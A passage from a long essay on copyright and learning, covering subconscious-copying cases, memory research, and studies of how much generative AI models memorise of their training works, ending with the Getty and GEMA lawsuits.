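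But disc jockeys testified that they had played the song on radio and television, some of it probably within range of Bolton's home in Connecticut. Ronald Isley said that Bolton had told him in 1988, "I have all his stuff". Bolton produced a tape of the writing session to show that he and Goldmark had created their song independently. On it he asks whether they are writing a Marvin Gaye song, and the trial judge thought a jury could infer that he was remembering the Isley Brothers' song and had confused them with Gaye. That inference seems strained, and it is harsh on a songwriter who was checking whether the song was someone else's, as a careful one should. The jury found infringement in 1994, and the award came to $5.4 million.

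The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in 2000. The judges admitted that they might not have reached the same conclusion about access, but they would not disturb a jury finding supported by substantial evidence. Cronin describes the opinion as almost apologetic. The case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to overturn a jury than of what anyone can remember after more than twenty years. The Second Circuit had been more sceptical in *Darrell v. Joe Morris Music Co* (1940). The two songs shared an eight-note sequence that made up most of each, and a witness swore that one of the defendants had heard the plaintiff's song. But he would have heard it seven and a half years before the defendants composed theirs. The judges thought that was a long time to remember such a theme, and they were not persuaded that he had copied it.

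### Knowing a work and taking from it

In infringement suits, courts use similarity both as evidence that the defendant copied at all and to judge whether he took too much. If a composer plainly knew an earlier song, a judge can sensibly accept a weaker resemblance as evidence that he copied from it. But his knowledge has no bearing on how much of the song he took.

The Ninth Circuit blurred this difference with its "inverse ratio rule", under which a plaintiff who proved a high degree of access needed less proof of substantial similarity. The rule was bad for people who learn from other artists, because a guitarist who had studied a record for years could infringe by writing something that would have been lawful from one who had barely heard it.

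In 2020 the Ninth Circuit dropped the rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin*, a suit claiming that the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" infringed "Taurus", a song by the band Spirit. Jimmy Page testified that he owned the album with "Taurus" on it, according to the National Law Review. The jury found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the songs were not substantially similar, and the full appeals court reinstated that verdict, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz (2020) reported. The judges wrote that the old rule "defies logic, and creates uncertainty for the courts and the parties" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Alters Its Approach to Assessing Copyright Infringement*, 2020). They did not change liability for subconscious copying, but an artist's admission that they studied a work no longer makes it easier for the plaintiff to prove similarity.

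English judges also hold people liable for subconscious copying. Lost in Music quotes Lord Denning, who said in a dispute between two music publishers that "even subconscious copying is an infringement." But the claimant must prove more about what the composer knew.

The leading English case, *Francis Day & Hunter Ltd v Bron*, concerned the 1926 song "In a Little Spanish Town" and Peter de Angelis's later song "Why". The earlier song had been sold as sheet music and records and played on the radio, and it remained popular, as Sipio, Cason and Müllensiefen note in their comments on the case. Its publishers still lost at trial, and Willmer, Upjohn and Diplock (1963) dismissed their appeal. Lord Justice Willmer thought the songs were similar enough to infringe if de Angelis had copied deliberately. To prove subconscious copying, the publishers had to show that he was familiar with their song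 and that his own derived from it. The appeal judges approved a list of factors to weigh: how well the composer knew the earlier work, how memorable it was, how similar the two works were, how likely coincidence was, what else had influenced him, and how good his own evidence was.

Zacaroli (2022), in *Sheeran v Chokri*, applied this test to Ed Sheeran's "Shape of You". Two songwriters, Sami Chokri and Ross O'Donoghue, said that its "Oh I" phrase came from the chorus of their 2015 song "Oh Why". After they complained, the society that collects performance royalties suspended payments on "Shape of You", and Sheeran and his co-writers sued for a declaration that they had not infringed.

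Both phrases rise through the first four notes of the minor pentatonic scale, and both sound like "oh why" when sung. They differ in rhythm, mood and the music that answers them. Zacaroli noted that people upload tens of thousands of songs every day, so the burden of proof cannot shift to the accused just because a song is on the internet. The accused must actually have heard the song to infringe it. If the older work is intricate and the new one is very close to it, a little evidence of access may be enough to shift the burden, but a simple phrase made of common elements requires more. This is also a sliding scale, but it is sensible because it concerns only whether anybody copied. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge declared that Sheeran had copied neither deliberately nor subconsciously. Bolton might have done better before an English judge, since nobody proved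 that he had ever heard the Isley Brothers' song.

### What psychologists have found

Judges accepted subconscious copying decades before anyone had tested it. The psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy ran early experiments on it in 1989. People in groups of four took turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Each person then tried to list her own items, and after that to add new ones nobody had mentioned. Although the experimenters told them not to repeat other people's answers, they did so in roughly 3 to 9 per cent of their responses. In later experiments by Richard Marsh, Joshua Landau and Jason Hicks, groups proposed solutions to practical problems and returned later to think of new solutions. People repeated fewer of each other's ideas when the experimenters had them consider where each idea came from.

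These experiments show that honest people copy without noticing, but a jury cannot use the error rates to estimate how likely a songwriter is to have done it. There are few sports to name, so two people can easily give the same answer by chance, while a melody is much less likely to match another for several bars by chance. The volunteers were also repeating answers they had heard recently rather than in their teens.

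Jaeger (2008), in *Does That Sound Familiar?*, draws on research into implicit memory, which affects what people do without their being aware of it. In a typical experiment, volunteers see a list of words that includes "carriage". Later they complete a fragment that could become either "carriage" or "marriage". They choose words from the list more often than they would by chance, even when they don't recognise those words. Other researchers have found the same effect with fragments of pictures. In 2004 one group repeatedly played fourteen words to surgical patients under anaesthetic. The patients could not recall the words afterwards, but they still used them to complete fragments more often than they would have by chance.

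Concentration seems to affect implicit memory less than ordinary memory. Jaeger infers that a painter may be as likely to copy a picture she glimpsed once as one she studied for an hour. If so, avoiding close study of other people's work would not protect her much.

Jaeger describes a musical experiment by Gustav Kuhn and Zoltan Dienes that is more relevant to learning a style than to plagiarism. Volunteers listened to tunes composed according to rules, such as inverting a group of notes. They picked up the rules without consciously learning them, and the experience influenced which new tunes they preferred. People absorb a musical style in roughly the same way, and copyright does not protect such rules. The experiment does not show that anyone reproduced a particular tune.

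Jaeger thinks it unfair to hold an unconscious copier fully liable. Such a copier does the same work as an independent creator and believes she is one, yet she may owe damages because she once glimpsed the earlier picture, while an independent creator owes nothing. The threat of damages cannot deter her from copying she is unaware of, and may discourage her from creating at all. Jaeger would have judges presume that copying was conscious, but let defendants escape liability by proving that it was not. Kern and Harrison would presumably both have won under this rule, since the judges believed that they had not copied knowingly.

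The point about deterrence is only partly right. A composer cannot decide not to copy unconsciously, but she can play a new tune to other people and ask whether they know it. Experiments by Marsh and his colleagues suggest that asking oneself where an idea came from also helps. The case for liability is stronger when she keeps earning money from somebody else's melody after its owner has pointed it out. The research best supports requiring good evidence that the defendant had encountered the earlier work. Jaeger acknowledges that the studies do not address how long implicit memories last, so they offer little support for the theory that Bolton remembered an obscure single for more than twenty years.

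### Who pays for learning

Good intentions do not excuse a person who copies a work to study it. Brauneis gives the example of a reader who photocopies an entire library novel to keep at home and reread for inspiration. No reasonable version of fair use would cover this, even if she swore truthfully that nothing she wrote would ever resemble the novel. In many other countries she could make the copy lawfully, but governments there put a levy on copying equipment and blank media and pass the money to authors and copyright owners.

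Fair use protects only some of the copying teachers do. Three publishers sued Georgia State University over forty-eight book excerpts it had given to students, and after more than a decade a federal judge found thirty-seven fair and eleven unfair. Copying one chapter that made up 6.25 per cent of a book was fair, but copying two chapters that made up 12.5 per cent of another was not. Copying 1.58 per cent of a research handbook was also unfair, largely because the publisher had shown that people would pay to license excerpts from it.

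Brauneis infers that human authors usually pay, directly or indirectly, for what they learn from. The average American household owns about 114 books, most of which somebody bought. Public libraries held about 1.77 billion items in 2019 and made 2.98 billion loans that year, fewer than two per item on average. The first sale doctrine makes this lending lawful by allowing the owner of a lawful copy to lend, resell or give it away. These figures show that people pay for a great many books, but not that they pay for most of what they learn from. A young illustrator can learn a great deal from pictures that other illustrators post online without paying any of them. Brauneis replies that the owners chose to display their work for free, for reputation or advertising income, and could have chosen otherwise.

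People who buy a book pay for the copy, not for learning from it. A novel costs the same whether or not the buyer learns to write from it, and once she has the copy she can learn from it as much as she likes.

Brauneis explains why authors should pay one another anything by adapting an argument that Dawn Nunziato made in 2002, which uses John Rawls's method of choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society. Suppose an author had to choose copyright rules without knowing which generation she would belong to. A rule that let anyone copy any work in order to learn from it would suit her only if she lived in the last generation, when she could copy earlier authors and no later ones could copy her. In any other generation, she would probably want later authors to pay her something for a limited time, and would accept paying earlier ones. This is a reasonable argument against a total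 exemption for learning, but it doesn't establish how large the payments should be or how long they should last.

### What happens after an unlawful copy

The law on remedies is more favorable to learners. Brauneis imagines a young writer who makes an unlawful copy of Hemingway's *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, learns from it, and writes a novel called *For Whom the Ringtone Rings*, which critics praise for its short, sharp sentences. The novel earns a million dollars, and schools assign it in place of Hemingway's book, whose sales fall by $500,000. If the new novel is not substantially similar to the old one, the Hemingway estate can recover at most the profit on the one copy the writer should have bought. It cannot claim the million dollars or compensation for the lost sales, and it cannot stop anyone from selling the new book.

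The writer may well have been unable to write the new novel without the unlawful copy. But damages are for harm done by the infringement, and the estate lost its school sales to a lawful book. Lawyers call the opposite approach, which would count those lost sales because the novel depended on an unlawful copy, the "fruit of the poisonous tree", a phrase from criminal procedure for evidence that the police find by unlawful means. Brauneis cites Pamela Samuelson, who collected several decisions rejecting that approach in copyright. American judges can also award statutory damages, within a range that Congress set, without proof of loss. Brauneis argues that they should not increase these to reflect the value of what the writer learned.

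The second premise, that people are free to learn from works, therefore holds for experiencing a work, remembering it, and using what was learned to make something that takes none of its protected expression. It does not cover making copies to learn from, or reproducing the protected expression later, even from memory.

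## What does a generative model keep from the works it is trained on?

A trained image generator is a very long list of numbers, so nobody can open it and look for Hollie Mengert's illustrations. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that even the people who build such models typically don't know exactly what the models retain or where. Researchers have to infer it from how training works, the size of the finished file and what the model produces. Their results suggest that models keep very little of most works and nearly all of a few, which tend to be famous or to appear many times in the training data.

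### How training works

Stable Diffusion and similar image generators are diffusion models, which engineers train to remove noise from pictures. In the description that Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, give, a program repeats the same few steps an enormous number of times:

1. It takes an image from the training set and picks, at random, a noise level and a pattern of noise.
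2. It mixes the noise into the image.
3. It runs the model on the mixture to get a prediction of the noise.
4. It measures how far the prediction is from the noise it actually added.
5. It moves each weight slightly in whichever direction would have made that error smaller.

The error, which engineers call the loss, is

L = ‖ε − f(√aₜ x + √(1 − aₜ) ε, t; θ)‖²

Here x is the clean image, written as a list of numbers, and ε is the noise, a list of the same length. The noise level t runs from 0 to a maximum T. As t rises, aₜ falls from 1 to 0, so the mixture inside the brackets is the untouched image when t is 0 and pure noise when t is T. The model f has weights θ and outputs the predicted noise. The double bars and the square mean that the program subtracts the prediction from the real noise, number by number, then squares the differences and adds them up. The goal of training is to minimize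 the average of L over all the images and many patterns of noise.

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the model again and again, removing a little noise each time. A written prompt can steer the result because the model was also trained on the images' captions. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of each picture, in a latent space where similar pictures have similar coordinates. Sobel describes researchers moving through this space from a watercolour of a golden retriever to a photograph of a bowl of fruit, and getting coherent pictures in between.

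The procedure never saves an image, as defenders of the technology often stress, but the noise added to a picture is easiest to work out when the picture is already known. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) cites a proof by Gu and colleagues that the model with the lowest possible loss can only reproduce its training images. A diffusion model therefore makes new pictures only because it does not fit the old ones perfectly. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) raises the possibility that copying is a consequence of how these models learn rather than an occasional accident.

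Language models learn from text in a similar loop, but they predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After "The dog barked at the", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, perhaps a high one for "cat" and a low one for "moon". The loss is larger when the model gave the actual next token a low probability, and the program adjusts the weights to raise that probability. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Lemley and Cooper also use these probabilities to explain memorisation. Given "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", a model that has memorised the first Harry Potter book puts almost all the probability on the token that comes next in the book, and it continues to do so page after page.

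### Dividing the file by the images

In 2022 Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, said that his company had compressed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, and a byte can store one letter of the alphabet. An uncompressed 512-by-512-pixel colour image needs three bytes per pixel, or 786,432 bytes, so the file has room for less than one part in 390,000 of each image.

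Sources disagree about the number of training images. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) also gives two billion, but Nasr and colleagues say that Stable Diffusion was trained on 160 million, which would leave 12 to 25 bytes per image. Either count leaves too little room to store a copy of every image. Ordinary JPEG compression might reduce a picture to a tenth of its raw size, which is still thousands of times too big.

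This is a good argument that Stable Diffusion cannot contain most of its training images, but it relies on an average, so it does not rule out that the model contains some of them. A two-gigabyte file could hold a thousand pictures of 80 kilobytes each in 4 per cent of its space. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* also reports that other researchers found almost a third of the two billion training images to be near-duplicates. A picture that occurs a hundred times has a hundred chances to change the weights.

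The calculation doesn't help with the Mengert model. Its thirty-two illustrations, at 512 by 512 pixels, would take up about 25 megabytes uncompressed, or roughly 1 per cent of the file, so they would all fit easily. That doesn't show that the model kept them, but people who cite file size to defend this sort of model are using a number from a different training run.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues count a text as memorised to the extent that having the model lets someone write the text down in fewer bits. But part of this saving may come from general knowledge. A model that can do arithmetic shortens the answer to "What is 2 to the power of 100?" even if the answer was never in its training data. To exclude this effect, they trained small models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. As they added strings, the amount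 the models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. An earlier experiment with invented facts had found about 2 bits per weight, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the plausible range at 2 to 4.

The same calculation works for text. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 500 tokens. Lemley and Cooper warn against treating 3.6 as a fact about language models in general, because it comes from small models, of at most about 20 million weights, under special conditions. Their warning is fair, but even if the figure were wrong by a factor of ten, most of the text wouldn't fit.

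Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, after carefully removing duplicates. The models memorised passages until they reached their capacity, and only then began to get better at predicting text they had not seen. With enough training text, they completed passages from the training set no more often than passages from outside it. A model therefore probably retains little of the exact wording of an average passage that occurs once in a huge collection. This does not apply to popular books, because people quote them and post them all over the web.

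### Near-copies of pictures

Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that image generators keep some pictures nearly whole. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each, for a total of 175 million. A model that is making something new should produce different pictures from different starting noise, so they looked for captions that gave at least ten nearly identical results and compared those results with the training images. By a strict measure of pixel distance, 94 of these results were copies, and the researchers found a few more by eye.

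The team recovered 94 of the 350,000 images it was trying for, or about one in 3,700. People often quote the result as 94 out of 175 million, which makes copying sound much rarer, but the larger number counts attempts, with 500 for every caption. One in 3,700 is probably too high a rate for the whole training set, because the team chose the images it was most likely to recover, though a search of this kind can also miss images that the model has memorised.

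The rate varied a lot between models. Imagen, a larger Google model, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images the team tried. It also reproduced three of 500 unusual images that each occurred only once in its training set. The same approach found none in Stable Diffusion after 10,000 tries. The team then trained small models on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of tiny pictures, and recovered 1,280 of them, about 2.5 per cent of the collection. Duplication makes copying much more likely, but a model can also memorise a picture that appears only once in its training set.

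Most of the pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion were not art. Photographs of a recognisable person made up 58 per cent, products for sale 17 per cent, and logos and posters 14 per cent. The team also defined a copy much more narrowly than the law does. Stable Diffusion can produce a recognisable new photograph of Barack Obama, but the team did not count it as a copy because it was not close enough, pixel by pixel, to any single training image. Under this test, Columbia's poster would certainly not count as a copy of Steinberg's cover, although a court would count it as one.

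In a study from the same period, Gowthami Somepalli and colleagues used a looser test for replication. They generated pictures from ordinary training captions, without looking for duplicated images, and compared them with a sample of 12 million training images. Slightly under 2 per cent of the generated pictures closely resembled an image in the sample, often because the model had reproduced an object or background in a new setting. The sample was a small part of the training set, so the real figure could be higher.

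Developers can reduce exact copying. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) traces some of it to the way Stable Diffusion pads a short prompt to a fixed length. Earlier versions filled the remaining space with many near-identical vectors, and this repetition amplified their influence on the picture. Version 2.1 removed the repetition, and exact copies became substantially less common.

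### Whole books

What a model keeps depends on the work, and research on language models shows this most clearly. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested fourteen models whose weights anyone can download. They used 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers are known to have used for training. They drew half at random and picked the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and some by authors who were suing Meta.

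They took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first fifty, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next fifty. This is the product

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each factor is the probability that the model gives to the correct token when it already has all the earlier ones. The product shrinks quickly. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent would complete the passage only about once in 200 tries, because 0.9 multiplied by itself fifty times is roughly 0.005. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1 per cent. They then moved ten characters along and did it again, all the way through the book, which meant about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Finally they worked out how much of each book lay inside at least one memorised stretch.

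When a model has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing an unusual passage of this length, memorisation is the only reasonable explanation. Morris and colleagues object that, in general, a model can produce a text without having memorised it. Cooper and colleagues checked for this by running the same test on books published after training had ended. In one 2025 novel, no passage came within a factor of a trillion of a one-in-a-thousand chance, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

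Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but there were large exceptions. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel and of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* lies in passages that a model would reproduce at least once in a hundred tries. Kadrey is the first named plaintiff in a suit against Meta, which develops the Llama family of models. Pythia is an open research model. The developers of all three models trained them on Books3.

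| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 99.2 per cent. Most of the differences were in formatting or in the use of American rather than British spellings. Lemley and Cooper report that the same model produced hundreds of pages of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from its opening sentence, but that they could not get it to reproduce *Sandman Slim* with prompts of any length they tried.

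As with pictures, the average is misleading. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but practically all of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Defendants in these suits cite low figures like the first when they call memorisation a rare bug. Ted Chiang described ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, and Lemley and Cooper endorse the amendment that some parts are much less blurry than others.

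Fame explains a lot of the variation in what models memorise. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had all memorised the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations that people have posted widely online. But developers' choices matter too. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised about 4 and 6 per cent. These figures are minimums. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B longer extracts from *Beloved* to continue, the share they could recover rose from about 12.5 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

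Brauneis wrote in 2024 that near-verbatim outputs were probably already rare and would become rarer, since no developer wants a product that works like a bad search engine. This may be right about what ordinary users see, because developers can filter a product's output. But in the weights of the Llama models, each new generation typically memorised more of particular books than the last. Researchers have also obtained long near-verbatim passages of copyrighted books from several commercial chatbots.

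*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that commercial models sometimes reproduced hundreds of words in a row from copyrighted books. Its claim that they could reproduce up to 85 or 90 per cent of some books, which interested people preparing lawsuits, is too strong. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts the first finding but objects that the percentage includes any match of five words or more, pooled over a great many attempts. Researchers normally require a match of at least fifty tokens, or about thirty-seven words, because a model that writes good English will eventually produce a phrase like "two cups on the table" whether or not it has memorised the book. Cooper also criticises the lack of a control test on books the models could not have seen. Cooper helped develop a rival measure, but the objection is sound.

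*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), by Cooper and seven co-authors, formally defines what counts as valid evidence of memorisation, partly to help judges assess expert witnesses. This matters most for lesser-known writers such as Kadrey, who can show that Meta used *Sandman Slim* for training, although almost none of its wording can be recovered from the models on these tests.

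### What the rest of the weights hold

If a perfectly trained diffusion model could only copy its training images, something must keep real models from reaching that point. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli proposed an explanation in 2024, in a theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models. A convolutional model processes each part of a picture using only a small neighbourhood around it, and applies the same rule everywhere. Because it cannot use the whole picture at once, it cannot match the picture to one training image and reproduce that image.

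Kamb and Ganguli worked out mathematically what the best possible model with these two limitations would do. It would compare each small patch of the noisy picture with patches from anywhere in any training image, and move it towards an average of them, weighted towards the best matches. Neighbouring patches can follow different training images, as long as they agree where they overlap. The finished picture is a new mosaic in which each small region looks like part of some training image. Even a modest number of training images can produce a vast number of these mosaics.

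The theory's formula uses the training images directly and needs no trained weights, so its predictions can be tested. Given the same starting noise, it predicted, pixel by pixel, the pictures that small trained models would make, typically accounting for 90 per cent or more of the variation. It also explains why image generators sometimes draw people with too many fingers, since working patch by patch does not control the total number. The theory accounted for less of the variation, about 77 per cent, in models with self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Stable Diffusion uses self-attention and written prompts, and the tests used small, simple pictures, so the theory covers commercial generators only in part.

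*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) adds that models pick up some pieces before others. In experiments with artificial data, a model whose training was stopped before it had memorised any complete example was still biased towards the most common features. If an artist's style consists of choices that recur from picture to picture, this suggests roughly how a model learns it. Mengert's way of drawing a face may be among the most common features in a set of thirty-two of her illustrations, but it is rare in a set of two billion images, which may be why the Reddit user needed the additional training.

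In 2024, Somepalli and colleagues trained a network to measure style. They used pictures with style labels, such as artists' names, so that the network gave similar numerical descriptions to pictures with the same label even when their subjects differed. They then compared artists' real works with pictures Stable Diffusion made when prompted with the artists' names, and found that it matched some artists much more closely than others. A high similarity score could be useful evidence that a model has learned an artist's style, but it might reflect a genre the artist shares with many other painters. The score also does not show which of the artistic choices common to the real and generated pictures are protected by copyright.

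### The collage machine

The artists who sued Stability AI in 2023 called Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool". Its defenders reply that it stores no images and creates each picture from scratch. Sobel thinks the facts can't settle this dispute and that it makes no legal difference.

The defenders' case is weaker than it looks. The journalist James Vincent wrote that these models store mathematical representations of patterns, not images. Sobel replies that a laptop also stores a photograph as numbers, which set the colours on its screen. The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz argued that a model's outputs are similar to its training images but not the same. But tinting or enlarging the photocopies in a collage doesn't stop it from being a collage.

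The artists' argument also has problems. Laying one picture over another produces a mess, but combining them in latent space produces a coherent image. Sobel compares the overlay to half an orange glued to half a pomelo, and the latent-space combination to a tangelo. Human brains also reproduce what they have seen, and nobody has explained exactly where mechanical copying ends and intellectual copying begins.

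Kamb and Ganguli have since made the factual question a little easier to answer than Sobel suggests. "Collage" describes what a small convolutional model does fairly accurately, though the pieces may be only a few pixels across. The legal point still holds. Columbia's artist infringed even though he drew his Manhattan by hand, and a mosaic of tiny patches from a thousand photographs might not resemble any of them. Whether an output infringes depends on what someone took from the work. How a model stores what it has learned matters more to the separate question of whether the weights are themselves a copy.

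The legal scholar Matthew Sag has suggested papier-mâché as a better comparison, because a sculpture made from old newspapers normally doesn't meaningfully resemble the articles in them. Sobel answers that blank paper makes equally good papier-mâché, whereas a model trained on blank pages would be useless. Developers need the expression in the works, and the model reproduces something from it. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces copyrighted text from the first Harry Potter book, while the Mengert model's pictures reproduce an overall look that copyright may not protect.

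## Is a trained model a copy of its training works?

In 1908 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a perforated paper roll was a copy of a song. The Apollo Company sold player pianos, which used these rolls to play music automatically. It also sold rolls of two songs without permission from White-Smith, the music publisher that owned the copyrights. American firms had made at least a million rolls in 1902 alone.

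In *White-Smith v. Apollo*, the judges found for Apollo because they thought a copy of a piece of music had to be a written or printed record in notation that people can read. A few witnesses believed that somebody with great skill and patience might learn to read the piano rolls, but most said that even the people who made them could not. The judges therefore treated the rolls as parts of a machine. Justice Holmes reluctantly concurred, writing that in principle anything that mechanically reproduces a tune ought to count as a copy, and that Congress should amend the statute if it was too narrow.

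Congress gave composers a royalty on piano rolls the following year, but the narrow idea of a copy lasted until the Copyright Act of 1976. Congress ended it by putting the words "with the aid of a machine or device" into the Act's definition of a copy. The House committee named *White-Smith* as a source of the artificial distinctions it wanted to remove. A DVD is now plainly a copy of a film, although nobody can see the film by staring at the disc. (An object that holds only recorded sound, such as a piano roll, is technically a "phonorecord", but the right to reproduce a work covers both.)

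In American law, whether someone can get a work back out of a model's weights matters more than whether anyone can read them, so AI developers cannot defend themselves by pointing out that the weights are unreadable.

### The argument from recovery

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that some models are copies in the statutory sense. They treat a work as memorised if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. The weights are stored on a disk, which is a material object, for much more than a transitory time. Anyone with suitable software can use them to perceive the memorised work. On this view, a model that has memorised *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a copy of it for the same reason that a DVD is a copy of a film.

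Under this argument, a model is a copy only of the training works it has memorised. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept that not all learning is memorisation and that models generalise a great deal from large amounts of data. Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce most of the first Harry Potter novel but almost none of *Sandman Slim*, would be a copy of the first book and not of the second. They also insist that memorisation happens during training. When a chatbot reproduces a memorised passage, it draws on what is already in the weights, so the developer cannot put all the responsibility on the user who typed the prompt.

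Sobel points out that a laptop also stores a photograph as numbers, which answers the simplest version of the common reply that weights are only statistics about the training data. The definition of a copy doesn't require a work to have its own place within the object. This answers a better version of the reply, which is that each photograph has its own file, while the same weights help to produce millions of different texts, and nobody can point to the ones that hold *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Those facts are true, but if someone used a cipher to scramble a novel and a cookery book together, so that every character in the file depended on both, she would still have copied the novel.

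Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, objects that a model's ability to reproduce a work doesn't show that the model stores it. This is right in general, since a typewriter can reproduce *Nineteen Eighty-Four* without storing it, and so can a program that prints random letters, given enough time. But the typist has to supply the novel, and a reader has to recognise it among the random letters. A user who types one opening sentence into a model and gets back hundreds of correct pages has done neither, so unless the program is looking the book up online, the words must come from the weights.

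The objection is stronger when recall is poor. Suppose a model produces a particular fifty-token passage only once in a thousand tries. The model may give every correct token a probability of about 87 per cent, since 0.87 multiplied by itself fifty times is roughly 0.001. A user who sets the program to choose the most likely token every time will then get the whole passage on the first attempt. Alternatively, the model may rate a wrong token above the right one at several points. The correct passage is then one of a thousand plausible versions, and only somebody who already has the book can pick it out. Calling the model a copy of the passage seems hard to justify in this second case, although both cases would produce the same figure in a study of memorisation.

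*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) takes the position in its title, which has some merit. Computer scientists count a passage as memorised whether or not anyone owns it, so a model that recites the King James Bible has memorised it even though American copyright doesn't protect that text. Even if a model's weights are a copy of protected text, the model might still be lawful, because the developer could have permission or a defence such as fair use.

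American courts have not settled whether a trained model is a copy of its training works, though in *Andersen v. Stability AI* a federal judge let artists proceed with the claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains their works. Two European courts ruled on versions of the question a week apart in November 2025, and newspapers tended to present the rulings as opposites.

### Getty's photographs

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England, alleging that the company had scraped millions of Getty's photographs from the web to train Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped most of its copyright case. It gave up its claim about training because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom, and its claim about the model's output because Stability had blocked the prompts in question.

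The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) is largely about trade marks. Some of the pictures Stable Diffusion produced had versions of Getty's watermark on them, and Getty won part of its trade mark claim. On copyright, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had to decide a narrow point about imports. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a business infringes if it imports or distributes an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright.

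Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them involved copying its photographs, which would have been infringement if done in Britain. It expressly did not claim that the weights contained any of the photographs. Getty's lawyer warned that if the court rejected this argument, a company could do its copying abroad and bring the results into the country.

Stability first argued that an "article" must be tangible, and that a file downloaded from the internet is not. The judge disagreed. Parliament had defined copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and she thought this wide enough to cover cloud storage, which nobody had in 1988. If only tangible things counted, copyright owners would have no protection when people traded copies electronically. This part of the judgment favours copyright owners and deserves more attention than it has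 had.

Stability's second answer succeeded. The judge held that an infringing copy must be a copy, at least for a moment. She relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 decision that a memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held copied data, which it did for a fraction of a second. In her view, Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy. They were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" in training, and the copying elsewhere during development was irrelevant.

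Part of the evidence for this came from an expert witness, Professor Brox, who calculated from the file size that the weights could not store all the images. The experts also agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorise some images and produce nearly identical ones, but nobody produced evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's photographs.

Getty may have given up its better argument by conceding that the weights contained no copies. On another issue, the judge quoted a February 2023 email in which a Stability employee called models in development "not releasable" because of several problems, including that they replicated copyrighted artworks. But a claimant needs to find its own works in the model, and researchers have recovered very few of Stable Diffusion's training images.

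The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. Her short ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), called the point novel and important, and one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". The law firm Burges Salmon says the main question is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that Getty was about to argue its case in the Court of Appeal. The appeal concerns the import claim, so it cannot decide whether training in Britain would infringe.

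### GEMA's lyrics

GEMA collects royalties in Germany for composers, lyricists and music publishers. It sued OpenAI in Munich over nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", as Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* recounts. GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the models behind ChatGPT, had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word. OpenAI replied that its models store no particular training text and only reflect what they have learned from the whole training set. It also argued that users, who write the prompts, are responsible for the output.

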